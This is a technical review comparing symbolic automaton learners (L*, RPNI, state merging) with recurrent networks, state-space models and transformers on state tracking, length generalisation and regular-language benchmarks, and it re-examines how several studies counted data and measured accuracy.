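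Chung and colleagues trained 13 recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, addition modulo 6 and tracking the order of three objects. The table gives, for some of the models, the longest tested sequence on which accuracy was still at least 90 per cent, taking the better of a one-layer and a two-layer version:

| Model | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
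|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Token-gated network | affine | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network with tanh | state-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated network | state-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

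Parity is a weak test because an affine update can switch between two states by reflecting the hidden vector about the midpoint between them. An error then changes sign at each switch but does not grow, and the output stays correct as long as the error is smaller than half the distance between the states. The token-gated network's success on the third task shows that an affine model can sometimes track a state for a very long time without correcting its errors. The figures are the best from a search over settings and three random seeds, so they do not show how reliably training produces such models.

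Two measurements support the explanation. In the first, the researchers added random noise to the hidden vector at step 20 and tracked its difference from the hidden vector in an undisturbed run. In the two state-dependent models, the difference shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in Mamba and its variants, but only because these models let everything in the hidden vector decay. In the token-gated network, it grew. In the second, the researchers compared the spread of the hidden vectors for one state with the distance to the nearest other state. On the task with three objects, the step at which the spread first reached half that distance correlated closely with the length at which an affine model failed (r = 0.87 on a logarithmic scale).

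Only some nonlinear updates correct errors. Models that replaced tanh with ReLU or a maximum also reached length 1,000 on the third task, but those that replaced it with a normalisation of the whole vector did not. State-dependent updates also rule out the exact parallel computation that makes affine models efficient.

The dense state-space model of Ebrahimi and colleagues is affine, yet with aligned labels it was accurate on sequences twice as long as those in training. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows accurate tracking over a limited length, since their longest test sequence had only 60 numbers. The theorem does not cover transformers, which have no recurrent hidden vector to correct.

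### How long the training strings have to be

If a DFA with n states and one with m states disagree on any string, they disagree on a string of at most n + m − 1 letters. This follows from applying the earlier limit on distinguishing suffixes to the two machines as a single machine with n + m states. So if the target is known to have at most three states, a three-state DFA that labels every string of up to five letters correctly accepts exactly the same strings as the target.

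No comparable rule exists for transformers in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a class of languages closely linked to transformers, and proves that no algorithm can compute a training length that guarantees correct predictions at every greater length, even for C-RASP with only two layers. For transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential, and the paper proves that no better bound is possible.

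*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives bounds that depend on both the number and the length of the training strings. Its transformers have fixed precision and no positional information except that each letter can attend only to the letters before it. Such a transformer can recognise only languages whose automaton never returns to a state it has left, such as "an a with a b somewhere after it". The bounds therefore do not apply to the running example or to parity, whose automata can return to states they have left.

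The proof uses an automaton that reads a string and detects whether the learned transformer and the target disagree on it. Suppose this automaton can change state at most C times. In a random string over an alphabet of s letters, each letter has a probability of at least 1/s of changing the automaton's state, until it reaches a state it can never leave. The probability that a string of K letters brings it to such a state is at least a(K), the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials with success probability 1/s. With N training strings of up to K letters, the transformer's error rate on strings of any greater length is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by N × a(K).

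For two letters and C = 10, a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is about 0.59, so doubling the string length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again to 40 reduces that number by less than a further factor of two, because a(K) cannot exceed 1. For strings shorter than ten letters, the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are. Henry and colleagues also trained transformers on one such language and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. For the same total number of letters, training on fewer but longer strings could give much higher accuracy.

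The LSTM succeeds with strings of at most four letters because these take the two-state parity automaton through all of its transitions, and the LSTM can reuse the same update on longer strings. Long strings help in the setting of Henry and colleagues because a string that is too short never reaches the states in which the learned transformer and the target differ.

### Whether a trained network contains an automaton

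A recurrent network that tracks a state correctly on inputs of every length must behave like an automaton, and researchers have tried since the 1990s to extract that automaton. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden vector into intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a state. Even with two intervals per number, a vector of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰ possible states, so the method does not scale to modern networks.

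In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) used L* instead, with the trained network as the teacher. The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. For equivalence queries, the program divides the hidden vectors into a few regions and builds a second automaton from them. If this automaton and the L* hypothesis classify a string differently, the program compares both results with the network's classification. If the hypothesis is wrong, the string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the division was too coarse and the program refines it.

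They first tested the method on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small languages over two letters. In the sixth, the number of 0s minus the number of 1s must be divisible by 3, which takes three states to track, as in the running example. The network for this language was the hardest to train. With 5,000 training strings of up to 100 letters and a label for every prefix, it reached only 78 per cent accuracy after 100 epochs, and the researchers had to repeat the training with other settings. Once all seven networks were perfect on their validation data, the program extracted the correct automaton from each in less than a second. L* would need at most a few dozen membership queries to learn the sixth language directly from a teacher if the counterexamples were short.

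The extracted automata also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on random DFAs with five or ten states. For five-state targets over three letters, LSTMs with a layer size of 50 scored 100 per cent on the test sets, but the automata extracted from them had 10.8 states on average. L* always proposes the smallest DFA that agrees with the answers so far, so an automaton with more than five states proves that the network misclassified at least one queried string. A network can therefore score highly on a test set without having learned the language. LSTMs with a layer size of 500 gave automata with exactly five states, even though they had more freedom to represent something else.

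Later researchers extended this approach to languages with nested structure, which no DFA can fully describe. Barbot and colleagues extracted context-free grammars from recurrent networks in 2021. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) continues this work with automata that read trees instead of strings.

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) adapts the other main symbolic method, state merging. Its program builds a prefix tree from strings labelled by the network. It merges two states if the network accepts both or rejects both and its hidden vectors for them point in almost the same direction. Each network had been trained on 100,000 strings of 100 letters, but 300 strings of ten letters were enough to extract the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages. For the seventh, the program found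 the correct automaton in three of five attempts and averaged over 99 per cent accuracy.

Extracting an automaton became easier if training continued after the network had reached perfect accuracy. For the sixth Tomita language, a correct extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 epochs of training than after two, although the network was 100 per cent accurate on the development data at both points. With more training, the extracted automata also tended to be smaller before minimisation. Merrill and Tsilivis concluded that training itself gradually merges hidden vectors that represent the same state, and called this implicit merging.

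van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed the process from the beginning. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on the parity of all bit strings of up to ten letters, and extracted an automaton after every epoch by treating each different hidden vector as a state. At first there were only a few states. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, much like the prefix tree with which RPNI begins. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton became finite and the network classified even strings of 10,000 letters correctly.

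Their explanation relies on the fact that the network's output changes smoothly with its hidden vector. Suppose two prefixes should always produce the same outputs, and the network already gives the right output for one of them. Moving the other prefix's hidden vector towards the first then reduces the error, so gradient descent tends to bring the two together. In a simplified mathematical model of two nearby vectors, they merge completely only if

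- no continuation in the training data is a distinguishing suffix for the two prefixes, and
- N × G^(n − m) exceeds a constant that depends on the network.

Here N is the amount of training data, m is the length of the shorter prefix, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and G is the factor by which the untrained network multiplies distances between hidden vectors at each step. G is below 1 when the initial weights are small, so more data, smaller initial weights and longer prefixes all favour merging.

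RPNI also checks the first condition before it keeps a merge, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment satisfied it. But RPNI works from short prefixes to long ones, while the network merges only prefixes above a certain length. The final automaton was much larger than necessary because many short prefixes kept separate states, but minimising it gave exactly the two-state parity automaton.

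The threshold predicted by the second condition appeared in the experiments. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network still fitted all its training strings but did no better than chance on strings of 100 letters. Beyond the threshold, it classified them all correctly. The results were similar for randomly generated automata and for a network with tanh in place of ReLU. The theory leaves out interactions among more than two hidden vectors, so it explains why merging can happen but does not predict how many examples a given network will need.

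Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and found no clear merging in its hidden vectors. Its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, did grow in number and then merge. But a transformer has no update that leads from one hidden state to the next, so these mergers do not produce the loops that let a finite automaton handle strings of any length.

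## An experiment with L*, RPNI and a state-space model on controller benchmarks

Researchers often test sequence models on parity and modular addition because their automata are simple. Fishell and colleagues instead tested L*, RPNI and a state-space model on 150 machines with a practical purpose, such as arbiters, lifts and kitchen timers. In March 2026 they concluded that the state-space model needs orders of magnitude more data than the symbolic learners, but their detailed results support a narrower conclusion.

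### From specifications to traces

The machines come from SYNTCOMP, a yearly competition in reactive synthesis that began in 2014, according to *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017). A synthesis program receives a requirement in temporal logic, such as "every request is eventually granted". It must construct a system that meets the requirement whatever inputs arrive, or prove that no such system exists. The 2025 collection has 1,586 specifications, as *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports, and 458 of them are confirmed in the competition's records to have a suitable system.

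The resulting controller reads several on-off signals at each step and sets others. For example, an arbiter reads requests from clients that share a resource and sets the signals that grant access. Each combination of input values is one letter, so a controller with three input signals has an alphabet of eight letters, and one with ten has 1,024.

Every target is a finite automaton and its traces contain no noise, so the central assumption of L* and RPNI holds on all 150 benchmarks. Fishell and colleagues acknowledge that querying a known machine does not reflect real applications, but they value the clean data for comparing learners. Their program makes each trace by walking at random through a controller's transition graph for 20 steps and recording the input and output signals.

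### Training and testing the three learners

The researchers ran L* three times on each benchmark, with random input sequences in place of equivalence queries. They first ran RPNI on 5,000 traces and, if the result was imperfect, on larger sets of up to 30,000. The sample size listed for RPNI is the one that gave the highest accuracy.

The researchers always trained the state-space model on 9,000 traces and tested it on 1,000. At each step, a learned layer converts the input signals into 32 numbers, and the model updates its hidden vector linearly and predicts the output signals. The researchers used a single learning rate and at most 1,000 epochs, so they searched much less thoroughly for a successful network than Ebrahimi and colleagues, who used 15 runs.

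A learner achieves "perfect emulation" of a controller if it scores 100 per cent on the test traces.

| Learner | Benchmarks emulated perfectly | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| L* | 116 | 77.3% |
| RPNI | 84 | 56.0% |
| State-space model | 50 | 33.3% |

This standard is weaker than exact identification. A model that gets one trace in a thousand wrong still has a 37 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 traces. The test traces are also the same length as the training traces, so the scores do not measure accuracy on longer traces.

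### Recounting the network's data

All three learners scored 100 per cent on the benchmark "arbiter". The network trained on 9,000 different traces, about ten times the 888 samples listed for L* and less than twice the 5,000 listed for RPNI. The full results list 1,800,000 samples for the network because they count each trace once in each of the 200 epochs. Counted that way, the network used about 2,000 times as much data as L* and 360 times as much as RPNI.

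In a training log for a similar benchmark, "abcg_arbiter", the network predicted 37 per cent of individual steps and no complete traces correctly after both 100 and 200 epochs. After 300 epochs it predicted 98.5 per cent of steps and 73 per cent of traces correctly, and after 400 it predicted all of them correctly. The 9,000 traces were the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from more computation.

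The log records accuracy only every 100 epochs, so the network's sample counts are multiples of 900,000. A network that became perfect after five epochs would still be listed with 900,000 samples, 180 times RPNI's smallest possible entry. Whenever RPNI succeeded on its first set of traces, this way of counting guaranteed a gap of more than two orders of magnitude, however fast the network learned.

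Networks that never reached 100 per cent accuracy have an entry of 8,100,000, even if they scored zero. That figure corresponds to 900 epochs, the last multiple of 100 before the limit. It is the amount of training the researchers gave the network, not an estimate of how much data would have been enough.

The gap between the network and L* is much smaller when counted in distinct traces. On most of the 50 benchmarks that the network solved, L* used between 888 and 4,345 queries, so the network's 9,000 traces are two to ten times as many. L* needed more than the network on one of them, "ordered-visits", where it used 266,715 queries.

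Even these ratios are weak evidence of how much data the learners need, because the researchers never gave RPNI fewer than 5,000 traces or the network fewer than 9,000. On easy benchmarks either might have managed with far fewer, so where both succeed, the experiment gives only an upper limit on what each needs. *Automata Learning Meets State Space Machines*, an earlier set of slides by Fishell and Santolucito, gives 1,000 samples for passive learning and 10,000 for the state-space model, a tenfold gap.

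### What the L* count includes

It matters a great deal whether the 888 queries include the tests that replaced equivalence queries, because testing often takes most of the effort. AALpy, the open-source Python library used for the L* runs, reports learning and testing queries separately. A sample run in its documentation uses 85 membership queries to build an eight-state automaton and 800 more to test it. The tests account for 90 per cent of the queries and 97 per cent of the input symbols.

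Fishell and colleagues give a single query count for each benchmark, and the pattern of these counts suggests that they include the tests. At least eleven benchmarks have counts between 888 and 959, although these benchmarks range from arbiters to a gear controller for a racing simulator. Many others have counts around 1,850 or 3,800. A fixed testing budget would produce such clusters, whereas the number of queries made only to build an automaton would vary with its number of states and letters. In an example in AALpy's documentation, the tester takes 5,000 random steps and restarts from the initial state with a probability of 9 per cent per step, which makes about 450 test sequences. A budget of 10,000 steps would make about 900.

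If this inference is right, L* built the smallest controllers from perhaps a few dozen queries and used the rest to check the result. These checks belong in the count because L* needs them to determine when to stop, but the counts for the other two learners leave out the checks they relied on. RPNI's training sets stopped growing once 1,000 traces from its automaton had all passed a comparison with the original controller. The researchers chose the network's best epoch by its accuracy on the 1,000 held-out traces. With one round of these checks included, the figures for "arbiter" become 888 for L*, 6,000 for RPNI and 10,000 for the network.

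The sequences also differ in length. At the example's restart rate, a test sequence averages about 11 steps, compared with 20 in the network's training traces. Measured in steps, the gap between L* and the network on "arbiter" would be closer to twentyfold than tenfold.

### Different tests of accuracy

The researchers scored the symbolic learners on traces from the learned automata, but the network on traces from the original controller.

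For L* the two tests are nearly the same. Its automaton has a transition for every letter in every state, so it must respond to whatever inputs the random walk produces, and the original accepts the trace only if all the outputs are correct. But an RPNI automaton can lack transitions that never occurred in its training data, and its own traces never reveal those gaps. RPNI's 56.0 per cent may therefore be too high compared with the network's 33.3 per cent, especially for controllers with many input signals, where the training traces are likely to miss some combinations of state and letter.

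### What an additive update cannot represent

The network's additive update also limits it, regardless of the training data, because the effect of a letter cannot depend on the current state.

Suppose such a network reads three letters of the running example and should accept if the number of a's is divisible by 3. If the output is also a linear function of the hidden vector, as in the basic equations, the network's score for "accept" is a constant plus a contribution from each letter that depends only on the letter and its position. The scores of aaa and bbb must then have the same sum as the scores of abb and baa, because each pair has one a and one b in every position. But the machine accepts aaa and bbb, so their scores should be positive, and it rejects abb and baa, whose scores should be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions, so more training data would not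 help.

The network can represent other behaviour, such as whether any a has occurred so far, for which it only has to add up the a's and check whether the total is above zero. Some of its 100 failures may therefore reflect what it can represent and others how it learned, and the accuracy figures do not separate the two. In a different experiment in the same paper, Fishell and colleagues remove the restriction by giving their network the combination of state and input. Using a separate matrix for each input letter also removes it.

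### Exceptions in both directions

On individual benchmarks, any of the three learners can come out ahead. The network saw 9,000 different traces in every case.

| Benchmark | Network accuracy | L* accuracy | L* queries | RPNI accuracy | RPNI traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arbiter | 100% | 100% | 888 | 100% | 5,000 |
| lift | 0.1% | 100% | 1,976 | 100% | 5,000 |
| collector_v2 | 100% | 100% | 4,345 | 6.5% | 30,000 |
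| ordered-visits | 100% | 100% | 266,715 | 100% | 5,000 |
| storage-GF-64 | 92.3% | 96.3% | 1,053,092 | 82.2% | 20,000 |
| chain-simple-40 | 94.6% | 0% | none listed | 64.2% | 20,000 |
| thermostat-F | 99.8% | 0% | none listed | 100% | 5,000 |

L* ran on a cloud service, and the researchers marked runs that timed out as failures. On at least 19 benchmarks it has an accuracy of zero and no query count, presumably because it timed out. RPNI scored 100 per cent on at least nine of these benchmarks, and the network scored above 75 per cent on 17 of them. L* has to try every letter in every state it finds, so a large alphabet can require very many queries, while a passive learner works with the traces it has. On "storage-GF-64", L* made over a million queries and its automaton was still wrong on almost 4 per cent of traces.

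Two of L*'s failures look more like technical faults. Its accuracy was zero on "SPIWriteManag" after 6,533 queries and on "SPIWriteSdi" after 8,624, although RPNI scored 100 per cent on both. If L* had stopped with an automaton whose every trace was wrong, its own random tests should have exposed the error almost immediately.

RPNI's failures are less regular. On "KitchenTimerV3", its accuracy was 11 per cent with 5,000 traces, 29 per cent with 15,000, 14 per cent with 20,000 and 94 per cent with 30,000. A larger random sample can introduce a new wrong merge if it still lacks some of the strings needed to prevent all wrong merges. Since accuracy rose steeply at the largest size, more traces might have brought it to 100 per cent.

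The network most clearly beats both symbolic learners on the nine "chain-simple" benchmarks, at least on approximate accuracy. It scored between 93 and 98 per cent on all nine, while RPNI scored between 63 and 65 per cent on seven of them and L* failed on at least eight. The scores hardly change as the number in the benchmark's name rises from 10 to 70, as one would expect if 20-step traces covered much the same part of each machine. But RPNI scored 100 per cent with 5,000 traces on a variant called "chain-simple-param-70".

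The network had no perfect scores on the chain benchmarks, so none of them counts towards its 33.3 per cent. If the standard were 90 per cent accuracy on whole traces, the network's successes would rise from 50 benchmarks to 74, while RPNI's would rise from 84 to only about 90. The network also scored below 10 per cent on 30 benchmarks.

### Hidden vectors and automaton states

Fishell and colleagues also conclude that the network fails to learn the structure of the states, even when its outputs are right. Their evidence comes from a network trained on "collector_v2" that, after 700 epochs, predicted every output in the test traces correctly. They ran 1,000 random five-step traces and recorded the network's hidden vector and the controller's true state at the end of each. They then projected the vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation and sorted them into clusters.

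If the network represented each state by its own compact group of vectors, the clusters would match the states. The adjusted Rand index, which measures this match, was 0.414, where 1 is perfect agreement and random clusters score around 0. Normalised mutual information, which measures from 0 to 1 how much information the clusters give about the states, was 0.600. The variance between states was only 1.89 times the variance within them.

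These figures show that the vectors for different states overlap in the two-dimensional view. The full vectors may still contain information about the state, because the projection may discard the directions that separate the states. A network can also represent one state by several distant groups of vectors. Van Rossem and Saxe found this for short prefixes, and traces of five steps have only short prefixes. Extracting an automaton from the "collector_v2" network, as Weiss and colleagues did with theirs, would be a more direct test.

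The additive update also makes it harder for hidden vectors to cluster by state. When the network reads the same letters after two different prefixes, the difference between their hidden vectors is multiplied by the matrix A at each step, whatever the letters are. This can shrink certain kinds of difference, but the shrinking cannot depend on whether a particular letter takes both prefixes to the same state. The weak clustering may therefore be a property of this architecture, and the evidence for it comes from one network on one benchmark.

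### Which part of the gap survives

RPNI and the network are the most directly comparable, since both learned from random traces made in the same way. On at least 36 benchmarks, RPNI scored 100 per cent with 5,000 traces while the network did not with 9,000. On at least 14, the network scored 100 per cent with 9,000 traces while RPNI did not with any set up to 30,000. RPNI's lead is substantial, though its more lenient test may account for some of it.

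RPNI's lead over the network also depends on the choice of controllers. In two related families, "ltl2dba" and "ltl2dpa", which supply 43 of the 150 benchmarks, the network emulated 16 controllers perfectly and RPNI 12. On the other 107, RPNI emulated 72 perfectly and the network 34. With a larger share of controllers from those two families, the network could have ranked above RPNI.

L* performed best, with more than twice as many perfect emulations as the network. It usually needed fewer queries than the network had traces, but it could choose its inputs. Its advantage therefore comes from both assuming a small automaton and being able to make queries.

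The symbolic learners reproduced more of these controllers exactly, often from fewer distinct traces. The factor of hundreds or thousands comes from counting each trace again in every epoch, so it is not a difference in the amount of distinct data. The experiment also does not show that the remaining difference is due to gradient descent in general, because this network cannot represent some simple automata. Training an input-dependent model on the same traces, with sets of 5,000 or fewer, would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learning method.

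## Fixed training sets: when neural networks beat RPNI and when they do not

When all the learners train on the same file of labelled strings, their data can be counted in the same unit. Researchers have compared RPNI with neural networks in this way at least twice, with opposite results. In *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (Avcu, Shibata and Heinz, 2017), RPNI did better than the networks on most tests. In Soubki and Heinz's 2023 comparison, which used a larger benchmark, RPNI did worse than every network. The length of the shortest training strings probably explains much of the difference.

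### Six small languages

Avcu and colleagues used six languages over the letters a, b, c and d. Three forbid certain blocks of adjacent letters. SL2 forbids aa and bb anywhere, b at the start and a at the end, while SL4 and SL8 forbid similar blocks of up to four and eight letters. The other three forbid a subsequence, which is a series of letters in a given order, possibly with other letters between them. SP2 forbids an a with a b anywhere after it, SP4 forbids the subsequence abba, and SP8 forbids abbaabba. The automata are small. The one for SP4 needs four states to track how much of abba has appeared so far, plus a dead state for strings that contain all of it.

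For each language, the researchers made training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings with 1 to 25 letters, half accepted and half rejected. Each of the 18 training sets had two test sets, one of new strings of up to 25 letters and one of strings of 26 to 50 letters, for a total of 36. The networks were simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, with hidden vectors of 10, 30 or 100 numbers. They trained each network ten times, for 100 epochs each time.

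RPNI recovered the exact target from 10 of the 18 training sets. The networks had a higher mean accuracy than RPNI on only 9 of the 36 test sets by the researchers' count, or 10 according to their detailed results. All 10 belong to training sets from which RPNI did not recover the target.

The researchers also tried stopping each run at the epoch with the best accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training data. The best network then beat RPNI on 14 test sets, namely both test sets for seven of the eight training sets on which RPNI had missed the target. On the eighth, RPNI and the best network both scored 100 per cent after rounding. The winner therefore depended almost entirely on whether the training set was good enough for RPNI to find the target.

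SP4 and SP8 show the two cases. The table gives accuracy on strings of 26 to 50 letters after 100 epochs, for the best of the three sizes of each kind of network.

| Language | Training strings | RPNI | LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP4 | 1,000 | 100% | 94.3% | 98.5% |
| SP4 | 10,000 | 100% | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| SP4 | 100,000 | 100% | 83.1% | 90.2% |
| SP8 | 1,000 | 58.7% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
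| SP8 | 10,000 | 63.4% | 67.2% | 81.1% |
| SP8 | 100,000 | 100% | 80.2% | 90.9% |

The first merge that RPNI tries, of a with the start state, shows why SP8 needs so much more data. The merge is wrong because the automaton has one fewer letter of abbaabba left to match after reading an a. RPNI rejects the merge only if the data contains an accepted string z and a rejected string that is z with one or more a's in front. The shortest such pair is bbaabba and abbaabba. The data is certain to contain abbaabba, because it is the only rejected string of eight letters and the researchers' procedure put 160 copies of it into even the smallest training set. But bbaabba is one of 16,384 strings of seven letters, and the smallest set contains only 20 such strings.

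Longer pairs would also work. If strings of the same length and label were equally likely, the chance that the data contains at least one suitable pair would be below 1 per cent with 1,000 strings, about 20 per cent with 10,000 and over 99 per cent with 100,000. For SP4, the chance would be about 70 per cent with 1,000 strings, because bba is one of only 64 three-letter strings.

The networks' scores on SP4 fell as the training set grew, so a lack of data cannot explain their low scores. On SL2, the largest simple recurrent network's score on the longer strings also fell, from 76.8 to 60.1 per cent. Since the number of epochs was fixed, a training set 100 times larger meant about 100 times as many weight updates. The scores also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In a single run on SL2 with 100,000 strings, a simple recurrent network trained by plain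 stochastic gradient descent reached 99.8 per cent, while networks of the same size averaged 71.8 per cent with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser. On most of the other training sets, plain gradient descent did worse than Adam. Part of RPNI's lead may therefore be due to how the researchers trained the networks.

Avcu and colleagues point out that the comparison is also limited because RPNI can infer only regular languages, while recurrent networks can learn some nonregular ones. A network may therefore need extra examples to rule out nonregular languages, even when the data is sufficient for RPNI.

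### The reversal on MLRegTest

*MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader test, with 1,800 regular languages in 16 classes. The smallest automaton for each language has a median of 11 states and a maximum of 613. The training sets again contain 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings, half of them accepted, but every string has between 20 and 29 letters.

Each language has four test sets. Two contain random strings, one with strings of 20 to 29 letters and the other with strings of 31 to 50. The other two cover the same length ranges but consist of adversarial pairs, in which an accepted and a rejected string differ by one inserted, deleted or changed letter.

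Soubki and Heinz ran three state-merging algorithms on 1,140 of the languages. They left out those with a 64-letter alphabet because of an error in the data files, and recalculated the networks' earlier scores for the remaining languages. The table gives average accuracy over the four test sets.

| Learner | 1,000 strings | 10,000 strings | 100,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPNI | 58.9% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
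| EDSM | 60.7% | 63.8% | 65.5% |
| ALERGIA | 56.0% | 60.9% | 66.0% |
| Transformer | 63.7% | 70.4% | 74.9% |
| Simple recurrent network | 70.8% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| GRU | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| LSTM | 68.8% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Two-layer LSTM | 68.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |

The transformer was the weakest network at every size, but it beat all three merging algorithms. With a hundred times more data, RPNI's accuracy rose by 6 percentage points and the two-layer LSTM's by 18.

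The networks' scores also depend on how they are trained. In a 2024 revision of the benchmark paper, the GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) averages 84.3 per cent accuracy with 1,000 training strings and 93.9 per cent with 100,000. It was more accurate with 1,000 strings than the earlier GRU had been with 100,000. The revised averages cover all 1,800 languages, but the extra languages are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the GRU did no better on 64-letter alphabets than on smaller ones. Better training settings are a more likely reason.

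High scores on random strings do not show that a network has learned the language. In tests by van der Poel and colleagues, the networks averaged 94.4 per cent across all training sizes on the shorter random strings, but 78.1 per cent on the adversarial pairs of the same length. The merging algorithms fell from 71.8 to 53.9 per cent, which is close to guessing.

### Why long strings mislead RPNI

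RPNI first compares states near the root of its prefix tree, where MLRegTest provides almost no evidence. Every training string in MLRegTest has at least 20 letters, so the first 19 levels of the tree have no labels. With a four-letter alphabet, most strings also have a branch to themselves after about six letters in a sample of 1,000 random strings, and after about nine in a sample of 100,000. From there, a branch is usually a single line of states with one label at its end.

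For example, on the language of strings with an even number of a's, RPNI in its standard order first tries to merge a with the start state. This merge is wrong, but RPNI can detect that only if the data contains two strings that differ just by an odd number of extra a's at the front. The chance of finding such a pair among 100,000 random strings of 20 to 29 letters, over a four-letter alphabet, is less than one in ten thousand. The program that Soubki and Heinz used may try the first few merges in a different order, but it too did badly on languages defined by counting modulo a prime number, where its automata had on average 311 times as many states as the targets.

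Across all languages, EDSM's automata were on average about 60 times as large as the targets, compared with 92 times for RPNI. EDSM's median was only 7 times, so a minority of very large automata accounts for much of its average. Only about 2.5 per cent of all learned automata had the right number of states. The RPNI automata that did had a median accuracy of 100 per cent.

The training sets nevertheless contained a lot of information about the targets. By the simple counting bound, about 11,600 random strings over four letters are enough for a learner to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new strings from the same source, provided it returns a consistent DFA with at most 11 states. RPNI had up to 100,000 strings and did far worse. Every target was a finite automaton, as RPNI assumes, but its greedy search did not find a small one. An exact search for the smallest consistent automaton might have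 done much better on the shorter random strings, if it could finish. The bound gives no guarantee for the longer strings or the adversarial pairs.

### Adding short strings

Van der Poel and colleagues left out short strings because some languages have very few accepted or rejected strings at short lengths. In one of them, the shortest rejected string has 12 letters. A minimum length of 20 ensured that there were enough of both kinds, though the researchers note that a lower minimum might have worked too.

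To supply the missing lengths, Soubki and Heinz added 25 accepted and 25 rejected strings of every length from 1 to 19, wherever such strings existed. This came to about 870 strings per language on average.

| Learner | 1,000 long strings | With short strings added | 100,000 long strings | With short strings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNI | 58.9% | 74.4% | 65.0% | 79.6% |
| EDSM | 60.7% | 75.6% | 65.5% | 81.1% |
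| ALERGIA | 56.0% | 57.8% | 66.0% | 63.7% |

The added strings helped because they were short. They nearly doubled the smallest training set, but the increase in size cannot explain the gain, since RPNI reached only 62.6 per cent with 10,000 long strings. For the language with an even number of a's, the short strings b and ab are enough to prevent the wrong first merge.

ALERGIA gained little from the extra strings, and with the largest sets it became slightly less accurate. It relies on frequencies, so a few hundred extra strings have little effect among 100,000. Some of its runs were missing because they took too long, so small differences in its averages are hard to interpret.

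With the short strings added, RPNI learned more from fewer than 2,000 strings than any of the networks in the earlier table learned from 1,000, and it nearly matched the transformer's result with 100,000. Soubki and Heinz did not retrain the networks on the enlarged sets, so this does not show that RPNI would beat them on the same data. They left that comparison to future research, and no later study appears to have made it.

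### Whether networks would also benefit

Short strings may help recurrent networks, since the LSTM of Ebrahimi and colleagues learned parity from 16 strings of at most four letters. Van der Poel and colleagues also suspect that string length matters. Their networks had more trouble counting modulo a number than those of Delétang and colleagues, who trained on strings of fewer than 19 letters.

The 2017 comparison on six languages is the closest to a direct test, because both RPNI and the networks learned from data that included short strings. RPNI matched or beat the networks whenever it recovered the target, and usually did worse than them when it didn't. But six languages are a small sample, and networks trained with today's settings might do better on them.

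Some networks can learn a language without training on short strings. For the language of strings with an even number of a's over a 16-letter alphabet, a GRU trained on 1,000 strings, all with 20 or more letters, classified 99.96 per cent of the longer adversarial strings correctly. The transformer reached 80.9 per cent, while the LSTM and the simple recurrent network remained at chance. A recurrent network applies the same update at every position, so evidence from the middle of a string can improve how it handles the beginning. In RPNI's prefix tree, the same evidence applies only to its own branch until RPNI merges that branch with another.

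For transformers, adding short strings might be the wrong choice. Henry and colleagues studied the trade-off between more strings and longer strings when the total number of letters is fixed. They calculate that the best length is roughly the alphabet size times C, plus a correction, where C is the most state changes possible in the automaton that compares the learned transformer with the target. For C = 10 and a two-letter alphabet, their formula gives 39 letters per string. In their experiments, more complex targets required more and longer strings, while the size of the trained transformer mattered relatively little.

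Their theory does not apply to parity. For the languages it does cover, a training set designed for RPNI could be a poor one for a transformer, and a comparison that uses only one set of string lengths may favour one learner over the other.

### A method that does not need short strings

State merging requires short strings, but other ways of reconstructing an automaton can work without them. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) gives an algorithm for data in which every string has the same length and a single label. The algorithm applies to automata over two letters with randomly chosen transitions, and to training strings chosen uniformly at random.

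The difficulty with such data is that each string shows only one continuation from whatever state the automaton is in, while telling states apart requires comparing several continuations from the same state. Cheng solves this with averages:

1. The learner chooses a short block of letters, the history, and two different continuations of it. It averages the labels of all strings that end in the history and the first continuation, does the same for the second, and multiplies the two averages.
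2. This product describes two independent runs that were in random states before reading the same history. By the end of the history, some such pairs of runs have reached the same state and others have not.
3. The learner averages these products over all histories of one length, and then over all histories one letter longer. The extra letter brings together about one in n of the pairs that were still apart, where n is the number of states.
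4. A weighted difference between the two results nearly cancels the pairs that are still apart. What remains is the average product of the two continuations when both start from the same state.

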